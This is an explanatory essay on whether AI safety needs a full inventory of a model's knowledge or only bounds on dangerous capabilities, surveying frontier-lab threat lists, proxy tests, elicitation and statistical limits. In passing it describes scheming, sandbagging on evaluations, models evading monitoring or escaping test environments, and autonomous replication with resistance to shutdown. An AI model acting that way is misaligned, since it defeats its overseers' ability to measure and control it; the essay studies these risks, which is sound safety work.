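# Does AI safety require an inventory of what a model knows, or only bounds on its dangerous capabilities?

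## Two standards for knowing what a model can do

The companies that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, cannot list everything those models have learned. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much this matters. Some think nobody can vouch for a model without such a list. Others think the list is unnecessary, because safety depends only on whether the model could cause, or help someone cause, one of a few catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic.

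Developers have no list of what a model can do because they do not write its abilities in by hand. They use deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a method in which a program learns tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text. The model gives each candidate word a probability, and the training procedure compares that prediction with the word that actually comes next. It then adjusts the model's "weights", the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that a similar prediction would be slightly better. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Nobody sets out to teach geography, but a model that gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is" makes fewer errors, so training encodes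 that fact in the weights. The model learns grammar, recipes and programming idioms in the same way, along with many things that no one was looking for.

This process produces no index of what the model knows. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for lay readers, explains on a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database" that the model acquires knowledge from its training texts but keeps neither the texts nor the knowledge in a searchable store. Such a model has billions or trillions of weights, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, information is distributed so widely across the network that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

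Asking the model what it knows does not solve this problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples in which a model's account of its own knowledge changed with the wording of the question. In one, the model correctly answered that it did not know when researchers asked it a question directly, but gave a detailed, wrong answer when they asked whether it knew the answer to that same question.

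*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) warned that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities, and that entire areas of competency may stay unknown until someone happens to type an input that reveals them. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compared training a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the laboratory can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can confidently predict few of them. More recent models still gain abilities that their developers didn't specifically train for. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task on its first attempt in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, yet according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for cybersecurity. Its abilities there came from general improvements in coding,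 reasoning and autonomy.

### Knowledge, capability and propensity

"What a model knows" can mean several things that we have to distinguish when arguing about safety. A model's knowledge is the facts and skills it has acquired. A capability is something the model can do, alone or with a user and tools, given suitable prompting or further training. A propensity is something the model tends to do.

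*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which a model must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. The red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. Any current model knows that 101 is more than 100 and can pick the larger number, but a model with even a slight preference for red will choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, a model with the same slight preference will choose correctly. The model's knowledge and capability are the same in both trials, so the mistake in the first comes from a propensity.

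The example also separates knowledge from capability if the sums of money are scattered through two ledgers with thousands of entries each. A model may know how to add and still lose track of the entries before it reaches the totals. With a calculator, it succeeds without having learned anything new. The definition of capability mentions users, tools and further training because they affect what a model can do.

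Propensities can also hide knowledge. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) points out that after the extra training that makes a model polite and cautious, it may refuse a question that its earlier version could have answered. The paper advises testing what can be extracted from the model's probabilities and putting less weight on the model's self-reports.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also use different mathematics for capabilities and propensities. For a capability, they use the standard model from the theory of examinations, in which the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, roughly σ(a(θ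 − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), so success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Take a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so a model does worse if it is too timid and takes the first option, or too reckless and takes the third.

To test the idea, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions easy enough that ability would not be the obstacle, and pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion. The propensities they measured on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. For safety, the shape of the curves matters as much as this result. A simple upper limit suits a propensity less easily than a dangerous capability, because too little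 caution and too much can both be faults.

### An inventory and a bound

The more demanding standard is a knowledge inventory, a complete account of the facts and skills a model has acquired, including those no one has thought to ask about. The less demanding standard is a capability bound, a justified claim that a model's ability in some domain does not exceed a stated level.

An inventory would let us look up what is in a model. A bound tells us only that a particular ability is absent or below a particular level, and we can establish it while knowing almost nothing else about the model. Similarly, to certify that a batch of flour contains less gluten than the law allows, a food laboratory needs a good test for gluten but doesn't have to identify every compound in the flour.

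A bound in this sense is an upper limit on what a model can do. A lower bound is an ability that a model has been seen to exercise, which leaves open how much more it can do. If a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, that one demonstration shows it can find flaws of that sort. An upper bound is much harder to establish because it is a claim about every prompt, every tool and every round of further training that somebody might try. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. A bound can be useful without establishing complete absence, provided it rules out the level at which harm begins.

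Google DeepMind's safety argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how developers can bound a dangerous capability without an inventory of what the model knows. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents it as two claims. The first is that, to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a working grasp of its own circumstances. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as tests on stand-in tasks indicate. If both claims hold, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, regardless of what it knows about organic chemistry or Sanskrit.

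### The reply and the objection

Arguments of this kind are called inability arguments, and they are the main reply to anyone who demands an inventory. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines their aim as showing that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. If this can be shown, the model's motives are irrelevant. The external review of DeepMind's case counts this as an advantage, since a claim of inability avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's aims are good. Most of the model's knowledge is irrelevant too, because catastrophes are difficult to cause. Each route to one has steps that someone or something must be able to carry out, and a model that cannot supply or assist with an essential step does not make that route possible, whatever else it knows.

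In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out what a person should understand before deploying an advanced system: the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its setting, and the justification for calling it safe. They ask for sufficient understanding, with more rigour where more is at stake, and they want decision-makers to state what they do not understand and whether it matters. On that standard, ignorance is acceptable if someone has identified it and can explain why it is harmless. The standard does not require a full account of the model's contents, and we do not usually demand such completeness in other fields. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) draws a comparison with clinical trials, which make claims about treatments more reliable even though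 they cannot cover every kind of patient.

The objection is that the worst surprises are the ones nobody put on the list. In its strongest form, it holds even if the reply is right about all the dangers that developers test for. Suppose a developer has named its domains, set a danger level in each, and shown beyond dispute that the model is below every one of them. The model is then safe in the listed domains. To conclude that it is safe in every domain where it could do catastrophic harm, we must also know that the list includes all of those domains, which passing the tests does not show.

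*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies a gap in how models are usually evaluated. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take precautions if it can. If it can't, they assume it is unlikely to be dangerous. The whole process depends on which harms people can imagine, but models don't learn the way people do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model trained on genomic data as well as text, which might spot biological threats that people would miss. As developers guard more thoroughly against the dangers they have identified, a larger share of the remaining risk must come from dangers they haven't identified.

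The objection does not show that any such danger exists. Gaps between the capabilities that matter and those that evaluators have assessed create only uncertainty, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The two sides can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model. Much of their disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Navaie places it on whoever claims safety, because some possible harms would be irreversible. But he also argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, since the range of inputs and outputs is effectively unbounded. This argument counts as much against building an inventory by testing as it does against treating a list of tests as a guarantee.

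### Three kinds of ignorance

"We do not know what the model can do" may mean that we do not know how capable it is in a specific domain, which domains matter, or what it will tend to do. These problems need different remedies, and an argument that resolves one may not resolve the others.

Developers may not know how capable a model is even in domains that everybody worries about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers knew of the danger but had no upper bound on what the models could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, treats this problem as general, because the worst behaviour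 that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible, and current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Better testing is the obvious remedy, and the reply to the demand for an inventory depends on it.

Better testing of the same domains does not show which domains matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to "unknown unknowns" and attributes them partly to the many different ways people use these models. Whether a given skill could lead to disaster also depends on who wants to use it and on how well hospitals, power grids and laboratories can withstand its use. Someone who knew every fact in a model's weights might therefore still not know whether the skill was dangerous.

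A model's tendencies also matter. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish misuse, where a person supplies the intention, from harm by a system acting on its own. For misuse, the relevant abilities are those people can draw out of the model, and its tendencies matter mainly because they determine what it will refuse. For autonomous harm, tendencies are central, and Barnett and Thiergart think we understand very little about them. A successful inability argument removes the need to understand them, but only for the dangers it covers. Tendencies still matter for any unlisted path to harm, because no one has shown that the model is incapable of following it.

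Experimenters have observed models performing worse in evaluations than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but did not show it.

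## How developers choose which dangers to test for

A developer cannot test a model for every possible harm, so it has to choose which harms to look for. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve developers that had published these decisions in safety policies. One element these policies share is the capability threshold, a level of ability in a named area of danger that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt.

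### From an imagined harm to a threshold

A developer first imagines a catastrophe and decides how bad it has to be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A terrorist attack with a known pathogen could cause that much harm, so biological weapons are a candidate for testing.

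Next, the developer traces the steps from intending harm to causing it. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to the release. The developer then looks for the stages where a model would make a difference. A novice may find the basic science in a library but not know why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, so OpenAI tests whether its models can help with troubleshooting. A model would make less difference to someone building a nuclear weapon, because they would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which advice cannot supply.

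Most candidates don't survive the selection criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five of them:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the level defined above.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
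- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

Anthropic's criteria are looser. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company prioritizes threats that are likely, could cause great damage, involve a contribution from AI that other technologies don't make, and still look credible when compared with history. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would give little early warning.

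Anthropic uses the idea of expected damage, which is each harm's probability multiplied by its size, added up over all the harms. A 1-in-1,000 chance of ten million deaths would rank equally with a 1-in-10 chance of 100,000 deaths, because both come to 10,000 expected deaths. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally.

Finally, the developer sets thresholds. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole engineering process itself once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it commits to halting further development until it has specified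 adequate safeguards.

A developer's threshold depends on who it expects might misuse the model, so a developer worried about a lone amateur would set a different threshold from one worried about a team of experts. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

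### The lists in late 2026

Anthropic's February report has four priority categories. Two cover chemical and biological weapons: known types made by people with limited resources, and new types made by better-equipped teams. Another is sabotage by a model that an organisation relies on heavily, and the last is automated research that advances fast enough to upset the balance of power or multiply other risks. Version 3.4 of the company's policy, which took effect in July 2026, keeps all four. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong about Anthropic's August 2026 report, counts three because it treats the weapons as one category.

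OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has five "research categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. These are areas where it thinks the threat needs more study or where a capability could undermine the safeguards against other threats.

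In May 2026 OpenAI added a second, broader document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

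The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers a similar range of dangers. Under misuse, it lists the same four types of weapon, as well as cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It deals with machine-learning research and misalignment separately.

| Danger | Anthropic, policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, governance framework | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
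| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Listed | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not listed | Research category | Listed, threat models still in development | Listed |
| Cyberattack | Not listed | Tracked | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Listed |
| A model acting against its operators | Listed | Research categories | Listed as loss of control | Listed as misalignment |
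| Manipulation | Not listed | Removed in 2025 | Listed, approach exploratory | Listed |

The lists also use different definitions of catastrophe. OpenAI's governance framework applies the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The threshold of 50 deaths is far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's own definition. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most serious cases, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. An attack that killed 200 people and did little other damage would therefore meet SB 53's definition but neither company's own.

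### The case for a short list

OpenAI believes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. There are good reasons to think so. Very few things can kill thousands of people or bring down a government, and scenarios for AI catastrophe that begin differently tend to end with the same few weapons, systems or seizures of power. The scenarios also share bottlenecks. A cult, an extortion gang and a lone scientist who want the same pathogen for different reasons face the same laboratory work, so a test of whether a model can help with that work covers all of them.

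Some entries protect against more than their names suggest. Anthropic includes automated AI research partly because it could make all the other listed threats "(and more)" develop very quickly. Similarly, one reason OpenAI gives for tracking cyber capabilities is that a model able to break out of its test environment or evade monitoring could compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk. A developer that can show a model is far below thresholds like these has ruled out some routes to harm that nobody has described.

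Effort is also a factor, because each category needs its own threat model, tests, outside experts and safeguards, and some of the tests involve laboratory work. Anthropic's February report covers four categories in more than 100 pages. The company argues that focusing on relatively few risks produces better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that these safeguards often generalise in part.

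Safeguards differ in how well they protect against dangers the developer has not listed. Controls that stop thieves from copying a model's weights work whatever the thieves plan to do with them. Filters that screen conversations for a particular subject are much narrower and would probably do very little against an unlisted danger. Anthropic acknowledges in the February report that its automatic screens for misuse such as bioweapons development do not target sabotage, even though sabotage is also on its list of dangers.

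A company with a short list can also work on dangers that aren't on it. Outside its four categories, Anthropic studies self-harm, political bias and the effects of AI on jobs, and it monitors the use of its models in cyberattacks. For these reasons, a short list is a sensible way to divide scarce attention. But to judge how much danger lies outside the list, we have to look at how the criteria treat the dangers they exclude.

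### What the criteria exclude

OpenAI has a practical reason for requiring that a risk be measurable, since a threshold nobody can test for will never trigger anything. But we can infer little about a danger's size from how hard it is to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting, an obstacle that would exist however large the danger was. It also cited the physical barriers to building a bomb, which do affect the size of the danger.

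OpenAI demoted autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown, to a research category because the threat models were not yet mature enough. OpenAI still follows the dangers in its research categories, but they have weaker consequences. For long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, the response OpenAI describes applies only if a model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category.

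Ease of measurement can also limit what developers test within a danger they have listed. Anthropic's concern about automated research extends to energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research because, it says, this area probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. These evaluations would miss a model that was mediocre at AI research but unexpectedly good at weapons research, even though such a model would fall within the danger Anthropic describes.

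The comparison with history has a different weakness. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This is a useful check on far-fetched scenarios. However, some attacks are rare because hardly anyone has had the skill to carry them out, and a capable model provides that skill. The exception covers these attacks only if someone has already noticed that AI could make them more common.

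A poorly understood danger can still get onto Anthropic's list if it is frightening enough and somebody has thought of it. The company gives more attention to threats that would arrive with little warning. It also lists new chemical and biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, even though it calls them "an inherently uncertain threat model".

No criterion can select a danger that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's plausibility test requires an identified causal path, and Anthropic cannot estimate expected damage without a specific harm whose probability and size it can estimate. The criteria can rank known dangers, but they give no estimate of the unknown ones.

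### Where the lists disagree

Companies building similar models have different lists of dangers. They agree about biological weapons and automated AI research but disagree about manipulation and, more seriously, about cyberattack. If the criteria reliably picked out the gravest dangers, the lists should be similar.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, agreed that society would have to respond but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. It also objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category.

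Five months later, Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a manipulation threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. OpenAI included manipulation again in 2026, in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. It still calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

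Anthropic is the exception on cyberattack. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target, and its Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. These thresholds affect releases. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

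Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, pointed out that the company's second risk report had no chapter on offensive cyber capability and no rating for it, even though the subject prompted more of the report's changes than any other. But when tests before release showed that Claude Mythos 5 was a large advance in offensive hacking, Anthropic kept the model from general release until it had safeguards ready.

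A company can therefore test for a danger that is not on its list and act on the results. But because Anthropic has set no threshold for hacking ability, it has not publicly committed to act at any particular level, and outsiders have little to judge its decision against.

The disagreement may come from different standards of catastrophe, even if the companies agree about what the models can do. A cyberattack can cause a billion dollars in damage much more easily than it can threaten civilisation, so it clearly fits SB 53's definition but less clearly fits Anthropic's. A company's standard may therefore determine whether a danger is listed before anyone has tested a model.

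### The promise of a complete list

Anthropic once committed to showing that its list of dangers to test for left out nothing important, which test results alone cannot show. The March 2025 version of its policy required it to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models for each threshold, and that no threat model it had left unevaluated represented a substantial amount of risk.

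Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), argued that Anthropic had no such case. Their counterexample was extreme persuasive ability. In the same policy, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive AI but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. The critics would have accepted a well-supported claim that the chance of catastrophe from such persuasion was below some stated figure, but they argued that a lack of understanding is no substitute for that claim. This seems right, because a company that does not understand a risk well enough to include it is badly placed to show that the risk is small.

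Collman and colleagues also wanted the case to cover all the unevaluated threats together, because small risks add up. If thirty unlisted threats each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. They therefore asked developers to estimate total risk, including risk from sources the developers had not identified, and to publish the figures.

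They found a related problem in the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which based thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and on the minimum set of capabilities each would require. Such thresholds could miss paths that nobody foresaw. Collman and colleagues added that there may be no minimum set, because different abilities could each be enough. In their view, a model might enable someone to engineer a pathogen through its deep practical knowledge of biology, its general ability to learn new skills, or its exceptional planning and delegation. If so, the argument from shared bottlenecks is weaker than it looks, because a test for biological knowledge could miss a model that gets past the bottleneck in another way. Google DeepMind has since added what Flynn and colleagues call systematic risk identification to its process.

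OpenAI's 2023 framework included a continual search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Collman and colleagues welcomed this but thought it insufficient, because a developer that identifies dangers as they emerge may find one too late. Their belief that advanced AI is very likely to end in disaster adds to their urgency, but their criticism of Anthropic's promise doesn't depend on that belief.

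Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer contains this promise. The company now promises to document its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, and to cover at least the four categories in its table. It also promises an overall risk assessment, but the policy does not require that assessment to account for threats the company has left out. When outside experts review a report, they judge, among other things, whether it contains enough information to assess "the identified risks".

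The promise probably disappeared in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists only one revision between the text that Collman and colleagues criticised and the rewrite, a minor change to a footnote about insiders.

Dropping the promise has some merit, because Anthropic had no established way to keep it, and published criteria at least give critics something specific to dispute. In the February report, the company judged the risk to be low in each of its four priority categories and, with this in mind, concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test. But that conclusion holds only if the risks outside the four categories are also acceptably small, and Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to argue that they are.

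## How tests are used to bound a dangerous capability

Listing a danger only identifies an area to test. To claim that a model is safe in that area, the developer has to use test results to argue for a limit on what the model can do. This is usually an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model is not capable of causing the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one as an illustration but does not claim that it holds, even for near-term systems.

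*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the steps for cyberattack. It starts with ways an attack might happen and derives "proxy tasks" from them, which stand in for the dangerous tasks. It then defines the conditions under which a model attempts the proxy tasks and connects the results to the claim of safety. Each step depends on an assumption, and if any of these is false, the bound may be too low. Biological weapons, which both OpenAI and Anthropic list, illustrate the process from threat model to verdict.

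### Choosing proxy tasks

A developer can't have volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them, so it tests the model for abilities a weapon-maker would need. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to pick abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker by removing a bottleneck, handling the hardest part of the work or letting the attacker operate on a much larger scale.

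OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, applies this idea to novices who want to make a known pathogen. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks, especially the "tacit" knowledge that people pick up only by doing a procedure themselves. It therefore gives the model four sets of questions about failed laboratory work. For one set, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The model has to find and correct the mistakes.

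As Barnett and Thiergart explain, a model's failure on the proxy is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability that the proxy measures. Experts disagree about what the bottleneck is. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the experts it surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, but that some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. If the doubters are right, a model's failure on every troubleshooting question would be weak evidence that it couldn't help.

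Developers can rely less on assumptions about which step is the bottleneck by simulating a longer stretch of the process. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, describes studies in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps with and without a model, to measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. Such studies need more people and time than a set of questions, and they still have to leave out the most dangerous parts.

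A proxy can also measure the wrong ability. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test of whether a model can discover flaws in software. The model may instead remember the flaw from its training data or look it up online. Testers can disconnect the model from the internet, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers have internet access. Something similar happened when OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, but recalled a different one and succeeded with that. Errors like these inflate a score and lead developers to take unnecessary precautions. They are less worrying for an inability argument than errors that lower a score, which may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

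### Bringing out the model's best performance

Tests often underestimate a model's capabilities because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to bring out the model's best performance. One cause is that the model refuses to answer. Astra scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning line, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

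OpenAI calls this adjusted figure "a conservative upper bound on performance". It is an upper bound on the score Astra would have got on those questions, in that setup, without refusals, but not on Astra's ability. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI says its evaluations give only a lower bound on what the model could do, since better prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work into steps) might bring out more.

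Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have not trained to refuse. This version doesn't always score higher than the ordinary one, so testers can't safely treat any single version's score as the upper limit of what the model can do. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, while on a test involving coronaviruses the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. Anthropic had also found that the finished versions of its Claude 4 models outperformed the helpful-only versions on a long virology task.

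Evaluators must also decide how many attempts to allow. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from its best performance when it has enough resources to get around incidental failures. On a set of questions about creative biological engineering, for example, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right.

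That reasoning would not work for hacking, where attackers can run the code and see whether they get in. For an attacker who can keep trying, the number of scenarios a model solves at least once matters more than its success rate per attempt. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model succeeded in 59% of its attempts at ten long attack scenarios, but solved nine of the ten at least once.

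All of this assumes that testers bring out at least as much ability as an attacker would. Developers do not always try to justify this assumption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 50% on this criterion. The policy listed prompt engineering, further training and tool use, but did not explain why these methods would match the efforts of the attackers the company was worried about.

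### Comparing the results with a threshold

The developer then compares the results with a level it regards as dangerous. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on this level while designing the test, because a dispute is much more damaging once the results are in. The table gives the levels OpenAI used for Astra in biology and Astra's scores. The first four tests concern OpenAI's High threshold, which covers helping novices make known threats. Scores on these four tests count refusals as correct. The other tests concern its Critical threshold, which covers helping experts create new threats.

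| Test | Threshold | Warning level | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures | High | 54% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | High | 36% | 63% |
| Packaging of a virus used to deliver genes | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Effects of mutations on a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
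| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests for High, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Astra did not reach the warning level on any of the tests for Critical, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. This second conclusion is an inability argument. OpenAI thinks anyone making a new biological threat would have to get past bottlenecks such as designing the pathogen, and it infers from Astra's scores that the model is not good enough at that work.

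The argument now depends on whether the warning levels are set correctly. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and it based the levels for its three new tests on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's score for viral packaging is fairly close to the warning level. If the danger begins at 0.50 on that test, Astra's score is already too high.

A safety margin offers some protection against such mistakes. Claude Opus 4's testers measured its "uplift", the average score of people with the model's help divided by the average score of people without it. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. A result in between would be inconclusive. Anthropic also set two thresholds for a pair of virology tasks. A result below 50% would rule the danger out, one above 80% would rule it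 in, and anything in between would require further tests.

The margin has to cover errors from every earlier step, including an imperfect proxy and weak elicitation, as well as improvements that other people make to the tools after testing ends. Ideally, it would be as wide as the largest plausible of these errors. But the developer has to choose the margin without knowing how much ability its testers missed, since otherwise it could correct the score directly.

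### What 300 failures can show

Even if every assumption so far is true, a model that fails a test may have been unlucky, and we can calculate how much room this leaves. Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a kind of task and its true success rate is p. The chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the success rate at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

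(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a model fails all 300 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 1%.

A success rate of 1% may be too high if an attacker can try again with little effort and recognise success. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. A short run of failures leaves the upper bound high. For example, Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges in Irregular's tests. If we treat these as random draws from a larger collection of such challenges, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 35%.

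The attempts must also be independent. Three hundred failures might come from ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the aim is to estimate what share of such tasks the model can do at all, repeating a task adds much less information than trying a new one. The effective number of trials may then be closer to 30, which would put the upper bound at about 10%.

A larger limitation is that the calculation applies only to tasks from the same collection, attempted under the same conditions. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set should do about as well on other questions from that set, but the tasks it is given in real use do not come from the set. The conditions include the prompts, tools, time and scaffolding. If someone improves the scaffolding, p changes, and the earlier failures don't bound its new value. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the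 same point about claims in academic papers, arguing that researchers who don't say how they elicited a model's performance have only described the results of one test configuration.

### Whether tests can ever give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. When a model fails a task, we don't know whether someone else could get it to succeed, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it could be. A model might also pick up a missing skill from information in its prompt. If it can do most parts of a dangerous task, or narrowly fails at all of them, it is hard to predict whether a few examples would enable it to do the whole task.

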